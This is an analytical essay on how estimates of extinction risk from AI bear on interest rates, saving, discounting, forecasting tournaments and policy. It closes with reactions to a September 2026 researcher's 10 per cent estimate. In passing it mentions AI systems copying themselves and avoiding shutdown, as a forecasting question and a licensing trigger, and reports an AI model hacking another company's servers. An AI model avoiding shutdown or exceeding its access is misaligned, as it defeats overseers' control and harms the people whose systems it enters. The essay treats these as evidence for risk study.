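If investors expected extinction, they would have less reason to lend money for 30 years. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish argued that the prospect of advanced AI should push up real interest rates (rates after inflation), whether it goes badly or well. People who expect to die soon want to spend their money first, and people who expect to be much richer also have little reason to save. In both cases borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract lenders. Under the efficient-market hypothesis, the EMH of the title, prices reflect what investors know. Long-term real rates were low, so the three economists concluded that investors did not expect either outcome within about 30 years.

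Their main evidence comes from comparing countries. Using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of expected inflation, they found that long-term real rates are higher where people expect faster growth. No such comparison exists for extinction, because it threatens every country at once. The nearest evidence is from the 1980s, when the economist Joel Slemrod found that Americans had saved less in periods when the danger of nuclear war seemed greater, but there were few such periods and many other things changed between them.

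Real yields on British government bonds were still low in June 2026, at 1.7 per cent over 10 years and 2.2 per cent over 30, according to figures Freeman and Groom report. Yields this low are stronger evidence against a high probability of extinction than against a low one. A 10 per cent chance of extinction within 30 years would make a 30-year bond about 10 per cent less valuable, which would add only 0.35 percentage points to its annual yield. A 50 per cent chance would add about 2.3 points, more than the whole 30-year yield.

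The prospect of explosive growth affects yields in nearly the same way. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) say that full automation could raise growth towards 20 to 30 per cent a year. Suppose growth is 1.5 per cent for 20 years and 25 per cent for the next ten, with δ at 0.5 per cent and μ at 1. If investors were certain of this, the 30-year yield would be nearly 10 per cent. If they gave it a 10 per cent chance and otherwise expected growth to stay at 1.5 per cent, the yield would be about 2.3 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if they ruled it out. So present yields are good evidence that investors don't regard either outcome as likely, but are compatible with Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI.

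A change of 0.3 points is also hard to attribute to any one cause. Freeman and Groom explain that British real yields differed substantially from the Treasury's risk-free rate for years, partly because of the central bank's bond purchases. Fear of AI could even lower interest rates, if workers who expect machines to take their jobs save more while they still earn wages.

Critics also doubt that investors who expect extinction would move the market, because nobody can collect winnings afterwards. These investors could borrow and spend the money now, but few people can borrow much for 30 years on good terms, and those who turned out to be wrong would have to repay it. Halperin and his co-authors point out that such investors could also bet that bond prices will fall, and profit if others become worried before the disaster. To make money this way, an investor has to be right both about AI and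 about whether others will become worried in time.

### A household's savings

A household that can't influence AI or the bond market still has to decide how much to save. Suppose its members will work for 30 years and then be retired for 15, with only their savings to live on. They have a 90 per cent chance of reaching retirement if humanity does, and an extra pound is worth half as much to them when they spend twice as much. Suppose also, for simplicity, that extinction could happen only just as they retire. Under these assumptions, the interest rate doesn't affect how much they should save.

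| Chance of extinction before retirement | Best share of income to save |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31% |
| 2% | 31% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |

Raising the estimate from 2 to 10 per cent lowers saving by less than 2 per cent of income, roughly £700 a year for a household earning £40,000. Most households are far less sure than that about their future earnings, health and investment returns. The estimate becomes important at around one in four. Even at one in two, the household should save more than half as much as it would if extinction were impossible, because it would be in serious trouble if it survived with no savings.

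For AI, the chance of disaster is only part of what a saver would want to know. Growiec and Prettner split p(doom) into four probabilities:

1. that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people arrives;
2. that it then takes over the main decisions in society;
3. that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start;
4. that, if they don't, it will fail to correct them when circumstances change.

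Setting all four probabilities to 50 per cent gives a p(doom) of 19 per cent and a 6 per cent chance of an economy that AI runs successfully for people's benefit. Setting them to 100, 80, 10 and 10 per cent gives a p(doom) of 15 per cent but a 65 per cent chance of such an economy. Two savers with these beliefs roughly agree about the danger, but the second has a much stronger reason to spend now, because they think they will probably be rich later.

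### The paradox of doom

If a higher risk of extinction makes people care less about the future, it might also make them less willing to pay to protect it. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that this is one reason humanity spends so little on preventing catastrophes. Its model has a constant annual chance of extinction, M, and a constant chance, m, that any given person dies while humanity survives. It leaves out every other reason for impatience.

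Let M be the annual chance of extinction and m a person's annual chance of dying from other causes. A selfish person multiplies the value of spending by (1 − M)(1 − m) for each year of delay, and doesn't care which kind of death comes first. Someone who values their descendants' consumption as much as their own can disregard m if the family stays the same size, because a new member replaces each one who dies. They still multiply by 1 − M, because having children doesn't protect a family line against extinction. With m at 1 per cent, a rise in M from 0.1 to 1 per cent raises the selfish person's discount rate from about 1.1 to 2 per cent, and the altruist's from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

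These formulas use the risk people believe they face, so an alarming new estimate would make people more impatient even if the danger hadn't changed. The effect also depends on people not knowing when extinction will come. If everyone knew the date, they would discount the years before it only for their own mortality.

The model gives good reason to think that extinction risk makes people impatient. The claim that extinction risk also weakens the incentive for prevention needs more support, because people in the model cannot choose a prevention programme. In Thorstad's constant-risk model, for example, higher risk does not weaken that incentive, since removing a given share of one century's risk is worth the same however high the risk is.

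The result for a permanent reduction depends heavily on whether people also discount the future for other reasons. Suppose each year of human survival is worth the same, and a programme halves the annual risk forever. If h is the risk and ρ is the discount rate for everything except extinction, the gain is

1/(ρ + h/2) − 1/(ρ + h).

| Annual risk before the programme | Gain with no other discounting | Gain with 2% a year of other discounting |
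|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years of present welfare | 1.2 years |
| 1% | 100 years | 6.7 years |
| 3% | 33 years | 8.6 years |
| 10% | 10 years | 6.0 years |

In the middle column, which matches the assumptions of *The Paradox of Doom*, a higher risk always makes the programme less valuable. With 2 per cent of other discounting, a higher risk makes the programme more valuable until the risk reaches about 2.8 per cent a year, far above any of the published totals. A government that discounts at ordinary rates should therefore become more willing to pay for this kind of prevention when its estimate of the risk rises. The paradox is more plausible for preventive measures that take decades to work, and for ordinary long-term investment, such as reservoirs or basic research with no bearing on extinction.

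Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, when people believe that an intervention will lower the risk. This exception is very large, since few people would pay for a preventive measure they expected to fail. It also explains how the same two economists reached such a different-sounding conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. There they imagine a benevolent planner who can pay to remove the AI risk entirely, and find that the planner would pay a great deal even if the risk were low. They tried discount rates from 0.2 to 5 per cent and a range of attitudes to risk. They report that a small constant risk from other hazards wouldn't change the results qualitatively as long as the planner discounts the future. The planner therefore needs an estimate of the AI risk but hardly needs one of the total risk of extinction.

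### How large a revision has to be

Allowing for extinction reduces the value of a future benefit in proportion to the probability that extinction comes first. A project whose benefits would otherwise be worth 10 per cent more than its cost becomes not worth funding only if that probability is above about 9 per cent. If the benefits would otherwise be worth twice the cost, the probability has to be above 50 per cent. Compared with assuming no risk, an annual probability of extinction of about 1 per cent takes a tenth off the value of a benefit ten years away. The same reduction requires an annual probability of about 0.35 per cent for a benefit 30 years away and about 0.1 per cent for one a century away.

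Replacing Stern's 0.1 per cent with the rate implied by Ord's total would lower the value of a benefit 30 years away by about 2 per cent. The estimated annual risk would have to rise by half a percentage point to offset the British government's recent half-point cut in its discount rate. Starting from zero, that rise would imply a 39 per cent chance of extinction within a century. A revised estimate may affect individuals' decisions even less, because they may discount the future more steeply. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33 per cent a year on average, although macroeconomists usually assume about 5 per cent.

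Small differences in the annual risk become important over much longer periods. A benefit due in 1,000 years keeps about 90 per cent of its value if the risk is 0.01 per cent a year, but only 37 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent. Managing nuclear waste involves periods on this scale. Freeman and Groom advise the Treasury not to use a standard discount rate for anything more than 125 years away, because errors in the rate compound. They recommend analysing the effects on people's welfare directly instead.

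## Whether estimates this uncertain should move a decision

Wide uncertainty makes perfect information about the risk more valuable, though it may not do the same for a better estimate that is still imperfect. For example, the programme with a threshold probability of 2 per cent might face a risk with two possible values, the lower of which is four times as likely. If the values are 1.9 and 4.4 per cent, finding out which is true is worth 0.4 units. If they are 0.5 and 10 per cent, it is worth 6 units, although the average risk is 2.4 per cent in both cases.

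No study can provide perfect information about extinction, though, and a study's value depends on how far its result should move a careful person's estimate. Suppose someone's best guess is 1 in 1,000, give or take a factor of ten, and a study then puts the risk at 1 in 10. If such studies are typically wrong by a factor of three, the person should move to about 1 in 25. If they are typically wrong by a factor of 100, the person should move only to about 1 in 400. (Both results assume that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.) When people know little about a risk, a good estimate is more valuable but usually also harder to get.

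### One model, two answers

The errors can be very large even when researchers agree on a method. Two analyses used the same simple model to estimate the chance that laboratory research on influenza viruses would start a pandemic. The model multiplies the chance of an infection in the laboratory by the chance that biosecurity then fails. Beard and colleagues found that the results differed by a factor of more than 10 million, so at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of more than 3,000.

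Historical records don't always make these estimates more certain. A researcher who compared two estimates of how often the most extreme solar storms strike could say only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". Another researcher, who estimated the chance of nuclear war, openly selected his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist.

Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of structured methods for questioning experts, such as the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see how the others answered, and answer again. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method to ask 272 experts which AI risks matter most and how severe they could become. Combining answers this way reduces individual errors, but not errors that all the experts share.

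### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether argument could bring specialists and superforecasters closer to agreement. Their median forecasts of extinction by 2100 were 6 per cent among specialists and 1 per cent among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, and later tried to persuade the other group. Forecasts of extinction could not be scored in time to reward accuracy, so the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Clancy called the tournament the gold standard for estimating the risk of biological catastrophe,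 but noted that its forecasts could still be wrong.

The groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave it a 3 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 per cent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that the AI experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter giving 12 per cent or more and a quarter giving 0.25 per cent or less. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either group.

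Even the ranking of the hazards depends on whose estimates a funder uses. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 0.074 per cent chance of causing extinction, about seven times the 0.01 per cent they gave engineered pathogens. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are more than 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Extinction and existential catastrophe are different outcomes, which may explain some of the disagreement, but a foundation choosing between arms control and biosecurity would get opposite answers about which hazard is larger.

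*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the discussion below it give several reasons to treat the figures with care. People who gave a high probability for AI risk tended to do the same for biological and nuclear risks. That may reflect a reasonable belief that societies handle all dangers badly, or just temperament. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk unusually seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out. In a separate survey of the public, estimates were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds instead of a percentage. One of the institute's employees thought this effect would be weaker among people used to probabilities, but nobody in the discussion knew how much weaker.

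### Looking for questions that would change minds

Participants complained that replies in the tournament's written discussions could take more than a week, so perhaps the two sides had never properly engaged with each other. The institute tested this in 2023 with an eight-week exercise, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It involved 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31, and each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

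The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift people's views as much as possible. Questions about dangerous abilities did well. One was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the researchers expected one of the best questions to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. For at least half of the people in each group, some question was 5 to 10 per cent as informative as being told whether AI would cause a catastrophe.

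These percentages measure changes in belief, and the effect on decisions could be even smaller. Someone whose estimate fell from 20 to 15 per cent would still fund the programme, because both figures are above its 2 per cent threshold.

Part of the disagreement was about timing. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. But the worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups might therefore agree that AI safety deserves attention eventually and still disagree about what a government should do this decade.

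### Track records

A funder could instead trust whoever has forecast best in the past. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and the experts 24.6 per cent. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had given only a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent.

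That doesn't make the experts more credible about extinction. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so, and the two groups were nearly equally accurate across all the questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The institute also found no correlation between how accurate forecasters had been and how likely they thought extinction was.

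Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters underestimated it most over the previous 18 months and AI experts less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. These errors matter for estimates of the risk because experts think rapid progress is more dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if progress was slow until 2030, and a 10 per cent chance if it was rapid. Someone who expected slow progress should therefore raise their estimate. The sceptics in the 2023 exercise have less reason to, since they already gave a 90 per cent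 chance of AI surpassing humans at almost all economically useful thinking by 2100.

### Conditional and automated forecasts

Choosing between actions requires conditional probabilities, and recent forecasting studies include more of them. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI language models gained certain abilities, such as solving laboratory problems as well as a top team of virologists. A government deciding whether to test new models for those abilities can use the conditional estimate more directly than an estimate of total risk.

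Conditional forecasts can still mislead. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse if one party wins an election. The party may win because the economy is already bad, so the answer could be yes even if its policies do no harm. Similarly, forecasters might think catastrophe more likely if governments restrict AI, because governments would do that when AI looked dangerous. The restrictions could still reduce the risk. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is studying whether AI forecasters can distinguish causation from correlation. It is using a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed.

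The institute has also automated some of its forecasting with the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), described in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which takes the median forecast of four leading AI models. The table compares AIRO's results from 10 September 2026 with the answers the institute's human experts gave to similar questions in May and June.

| Catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity | AIRO | Human experts (median) |
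|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2030 | 1.1% | – |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

None of these is a probability of extinction. The models' forecasts also differ, ranging from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2050.

AI models have earned some trust on questions that are resolved early. One model matched the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark in July 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest that summer in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. According to Alexander, however, the institute found about a year ago that models did significantly worse on conditional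 questions. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) also reports that the models search the web before answering. They can therefore read the human forecasts, which makes any agreement with them weak confirmation.

AIRO also covers smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that people can observe these and might learn something from them about the larger risks. Researchers could then check some of the forecasts within a few years, though a model that predicts cyberattacks well could still be badly wrong about extinction.

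### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts of extinction from AI, but not to researchers, companies or other private decision-makers using them. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. They know of three ways to justify a probability, and think all three fail for extinction from AI.

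The usual way to estimate a probability is to count past cases, but no past case resembles extinction from AI. Forecasters have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, which provide little evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster can also reason from a tested theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Forecasters have no comparable theory of technology and government.

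The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement. The participants in the 2022 tournament explained their forecasts of AI disaster mostly with speculation that anyone might offer. Their record on other subjects gives little reason to trust these forecasts, because people can forecast elections well without knowing anything about extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare two hypothetical forecasters who always know the true probability. One reports it, while the other never goes below 1 per cent and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. The researchers calculate that, with one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better, and with another, around a trillion.

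These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on the rare events, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. If every question concerns an event with a probability below 1 per cent, roughly a thousand are enough. People would find answering that many tedious, but AI forecasters could do it. The test would reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks in general, though it wouldn't show that anyone can forecast extinction.

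They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to study it, and some scoring rules set no limit on the penalty for calling something impossible if it then happens. They leave aside most reasons why the figures might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom.

### Declining to act

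A government that declines to act is also relying on an estimate, even if it never writes one down. If it rejects the programme with the 2 per cent threshold purely on costs and benefits, it is behaving as though the risk were below 2 per cent.

One reader of the essay made a similar objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, the reader argued, it is hard to see how they can be confident about that. The reader accepted that this doesn't prove restrictions are right, since the uncertainty applies to both sides.

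The principle about burden of proof partly answers this. A court can acquit a defendant without judging them probably innocent, because the rule is that the prosecution must prove guilt. But people choose such rules partly for their consequences. Requiring strong proof before punishing someone protects the innocent but frees some of the guilty. Requiring similar proof before restricting an activity that might cause extinction could lead to a mistake that kills everyone. How much proof a government should require therefore depends on how bad that mistake would be and how much freedom the restriction would take away.

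### Policies that help at any level of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The pandemic measures that Shulman and Thornley proposed are a good example, because preventing another COVID-19 would justify their cost.

The same reader asked whether policies should also have to help if the risk is high. A policy can be worth adopting at every level of risk and still be far too small at the higher levels, so a government that chooses only policies that are worthwhile at negligible risk is planning as if the risk were negligible. Wastewater monitoring, for example, is useful even if engineered pandemics are unlikely, but if they are likely, a government that did nothing else would neglect most of the problem.

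Sometimes no policy helps under every estimate. The two groups from 2023 had final medians of 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent. Suppose that one of those figures is right. A measure that halves the risk has a net value of 500p minus its cost, as before.

| Cost of the measure | Net value if the risk is 0.12% | Net value if the risk is 20% | Confidence in the higher figure needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
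| 10 | −9.4 | 90 | About 9% |
| 60 | −59.4 | 40 | About 60% |

Neither measure is worthwhile on both estimates, but a government can decide on the cheaper one without settling the dispute. It should adopt that measure if it thinks there is even a one in ten chance that the worried group is right. Someone unwilling to give the groups any weights could instead minimize the largest possible regret. They would adopt the cheaper measure, risking a waste of 9.4 units to avoid missing a gain of 90, and reject the more expensive one. A reliable estimate would be worth most for expensive measures, where the choice depends heavily on which estimate is closer to the truth.

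A government can also agree in advance to act if certain evidence appears, as the space agencies did for asteroid impacts. It could pass a licensing law that takes effect only if testers find that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Sceptics who doubt that this will happen would expect the law to impose little burden, and many of them said that real demonstrations of danger would change their views. But concrete evidence may come too late, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge about existential risks in general.

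Governments are acting before forecasts improve. In June 2026 the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert surveyed shortly before the suspension gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

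### When an average hides two kinds of world

A single probability can also hide a split that matters for policy. Alex Bates based his contest essay on Carlsmith's model, in which AI causes a catastrophe only if six steps all happen. He asked 42 people from online forums how likely each step was. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

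When the probabilities of several steps are multiplied, a low estimate for one step affects the result more than a high one. If each of six steps has a 60 per cent chance, the chance of catastrophe is about 5 per cent. Lowering one step to 10 per cent reduces the result to 0.8 per cent, while raising that step to 100 per cent increases the result only to 8 per cent. The risk was below 3 per cent in about half of Bates's runs and 50 per cent or more in about one in twenty. The mean was 9.65 per cent, but few runs gave a result near it.

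An invented example shows how much it can be worth to know whether the risk is high or low. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 or 18 per cent, avoiding extinction is worth 1,000 units, and a measure that halves the risk costs 25. A foundation that has to decide now should fund the measure, for an expected net value of 22.5 units. Learning the true risk first would add 10 units to that, because the foundation would avoid a 50 per cent chance of losing 20 units on the measure when the risk is only 1 per cent.

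Bates's headline figure was 1.6 per cent, much lower than the mean of 9.65 per cent. He converted each result to odds and took the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. One critic argued that this is the wrong average for betting or making decisions. In the example above, the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a risk of about 4.5 per cent. This is just below the measure's threshold of 5 per cent, so a foundation using this average would turn down a measure with an expected net value of 22.5 units. The choice of average also mattered for the Future Fund's prizes, for which Bates first wrote the essay. His figure was in the range for the larger prize, while the mean was too close to the fund's own estimate of 15 per cent to win either prize.

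The geometric mean is better supported for combining forecasts from several people, since it has done well in comparisons of past forecasts. The critic's point still holds if the results represent different worlds the decision-maker might be in. Bates accepted that there was a case for either average, but said the distribution mattered more than any summary of it.

Another commenter objected to mixing one person's answers with another's. Suppose Aida gives each of the six steps a 10 per cent chance and Bjorn gives each 99 per cent. Multiplied together, Aida's answers give a risk of one in a million and Bjorn's give 94 per cent, so someone who trusts them equally should say 47 per cent. Picking each step's answer at random from the two gives an average of only 2.6 per cent, because most combinations include several of Aida's low answers. This method treats the steps separately, but if Bjorn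 is right about the first step, he is probably more likely to be right about the rest.

When Bates checked this by multiplying each respondent's own answers together, the mean rose from about 9.6 to 17.3 per cent, slightly above the Future Fund's original estimate. The geometric mean rose from 1.6 to 2.3 per cent. The argument that the risk is lower than people think therefore depends mostly on which average is used, though the split between low and high results is more robust.

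The estimate also depends on the model's structure. Carlsmith's model requires six things to go wrong, so doubt about any of them lowers the risk. The worried group in the 2023 exercise thought that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. If survival needed six steps with a 60 per cent chance each, the risk would be about 95 per cent. Disagreement among 42 people is also different from uncertainty about whether the world's risk is low or high, and Bates acknowledged that he was relying on the survey to represent the latter.

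Most of these criticisms don't undermine his advice to find out which kind of world people live in, as long as it is possible to find out. In the example with risks of 1 and 18 per cent, a study would be worthless unless it was right more than about 76 per cent of the time. One that was right 90 per cent of the time would be worth nearly 6 of the 10 units. The two groups' eight weeks of argument in 2023 produced nothing nearly as informative as such a study.

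## Persuasion, coordination and understanding as reasons to estimate

An estimate can be useless to the person who makes it and still change what someone else does. The foundation that was sure the risk lay between 5 and 30 per cent would fund its programme wherever in that range the risk fell, because its threshold was 2 per cent. But a minister with the same threshold who had put the risk at 0.5 per cent might act after reading a study that was no use to the foundation. Good's theorem doesn't cover this benefit because it applies to only one decision-maker. Baum's claim in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute summary could include it, since he doesn't say whose decisions an estimate has to affect.

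### Three uses of a probability

Rowe and Beard describe three uses for probabilities of catastrophe, each needing less accuracy than the one before.

1. To weigh the costs and benefits of reducing a risk, people need an accurate probability.
2. To rank risks, they need to know only which is more likely.
3. To coordinate different groups, they need only a figure that enough people accept.

Suppose one government puts a risk at 3 per cent and another at 40 per cent, and a joint programme is worthwhile for both if the risk is above 2 per cent. They can agree to the programme without settling their dispute, because both estimates are above 2 per cent. A group can also adopt a provisional figure so that its members can get on with other work, or quote one to officials who insist on numbers. In each case the benefit comes from what people do afterwards.

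Rowe and Beard warn that people easily misapply figures produced for another purpose. Stern assumed a 0.1 per cent annual risk of extinction for use in discounting. Anyone who quotes the 9.5 per cent a century that this implies as a forecast is treating an assumption as a finding.

### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human goals, replied in a post that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). Hubinger thought existing models posed little risk, but said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for superintelligence.

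In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate rather than fake. Coxon said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

Politicians and company heads soon responded. Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Within days Dario Amodei published an essay urging companies and countries to cooperate on the pace of AI development (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, said they wanted to do the same (Ronacher, 2026, *P(doom)*). The American president phoned in to a technology conference to calm people's fears, but Siegler (2026), in *AI's "No Fate" Future*, thought the call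 increased them.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the number. More than 1,300 AI workers had signed a letter in July asking the American government to help slow development, and OpenAI's chief scientist had urged "extreme caution" earlier that week. The figure wasn't unusual. In a 2023 survey described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 41 and 51 per cent of AI researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave more than a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, though over a longer period than Hubinger's. Harford couldn't say why this post drew such a strong reaction, but suggested the timing, soon after an OpenAI model hacked another company's servers. Coxon's resignation may also have counted for more than Hubinger's percentage, since giving up a job is a greater sacrifice than stating a probability.

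The statements may have helped with coordination even if they changed nobody's estimate. Stanciuc describes a trap in which everyone involved seems to believe the risk is real but nobody thinks they can stop alone. Suppose two companies each put the risk at 15 per cent, and each would slow down only if the other did. If both publish their estimates, each learns that the other is worried too, and they can start to negotiate. But they could get the same result by announcing that they would slow down if their rivals did, without giving a probability.

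### Evidence that numbers change minds

Many Americans were worried about extinction before Hubinger's post. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 survey in which 53 per cent of adults thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. It complains that people agree with such warnings and then go back to their chatbots. Their continued use is weak evidence that the belief has no effect, because giving up a chatbot would hardly change the risk.

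Support for regulation is a better test. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others, which could equally explain the support for standards. The trend also differs by politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Both groups could read the same published estimates, so the estimates alone can't explain the difference.

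*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares audience members' beliefs before and after one public talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, spoke for 13 minutes, and Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35. The average probability that 89 audience members gave to extinction or severe disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

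| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These people had chosen to attend the talk, there was no comparison group, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The talk also presented arguments, so the results don't show what effect a probability alone would have. On another question, 93 per cent agreed before the talk that reducing the risk should be a global priority, and 96 per cent agreed afterwards. Because most of the audience already agreed, a higher probability could not have changed their answer.

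Experiments that test the effect of a stated probability by itself are hard to find. A researcher could give some readers an article containing Hubinger's figure and others the same article without it, then compare their beliefs and, some weeks later, their actions. For now, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. The figure got Ronacher's attention but did not persuade him. After reading about it, he looked up other people's estimates and then read Amodei's essay, which he strongly opposed even though he agreed with most of its observations.

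People who want to reduce the risk disagree about whether numbers persuade. Some point out that campaigners against nuclear war and climate change convinced much of the public without asking them to think in Bayesian terms, and that opponents can easily dismiss a percentage as invented. Others reply that people used to reject arguments about tiny probabilities of enormous losses as a kind of blackmail, so it helped to say that the probability wasn't tiny. But a speaker can make that point by saying that disaster is likely, without choosing between 30 and 50 per cent.

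### Numbers that imply expertise

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that most people who hear "10%" from the head of a research team will take it for an expert estimate. Epidemiologists who forecast COVID-19 could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology. Nobody has anything comparable for extinction from AI, and Hubinger finished college only in 2019. Gold wants researchers to explain what could go wrong and leave out the number. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, similarly calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", backed by the speaker's reputation instead of a method. Even the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who recently put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, has said that anyone who gives such figures is making a wild guess, according to Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

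Hubinger's post gave no evidence for the figure, so Gold is right that it should have little influence on what others think the probability is. But without a number, listeners would have to guess whether "AI could kill all humans" meant a chance of one in a million or one in two. The number is also good evidence of what Hubinger believes. An official deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's assurances would want to know that the person leading its alignment research thinks the risk is above 10 per cent, even if that person turns out to be wrong.

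Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators. But specialists have forecast AI progress better than superforecasters, though that doesn't make them better at forecasting extinction.

### How publishing an estimate can do harm

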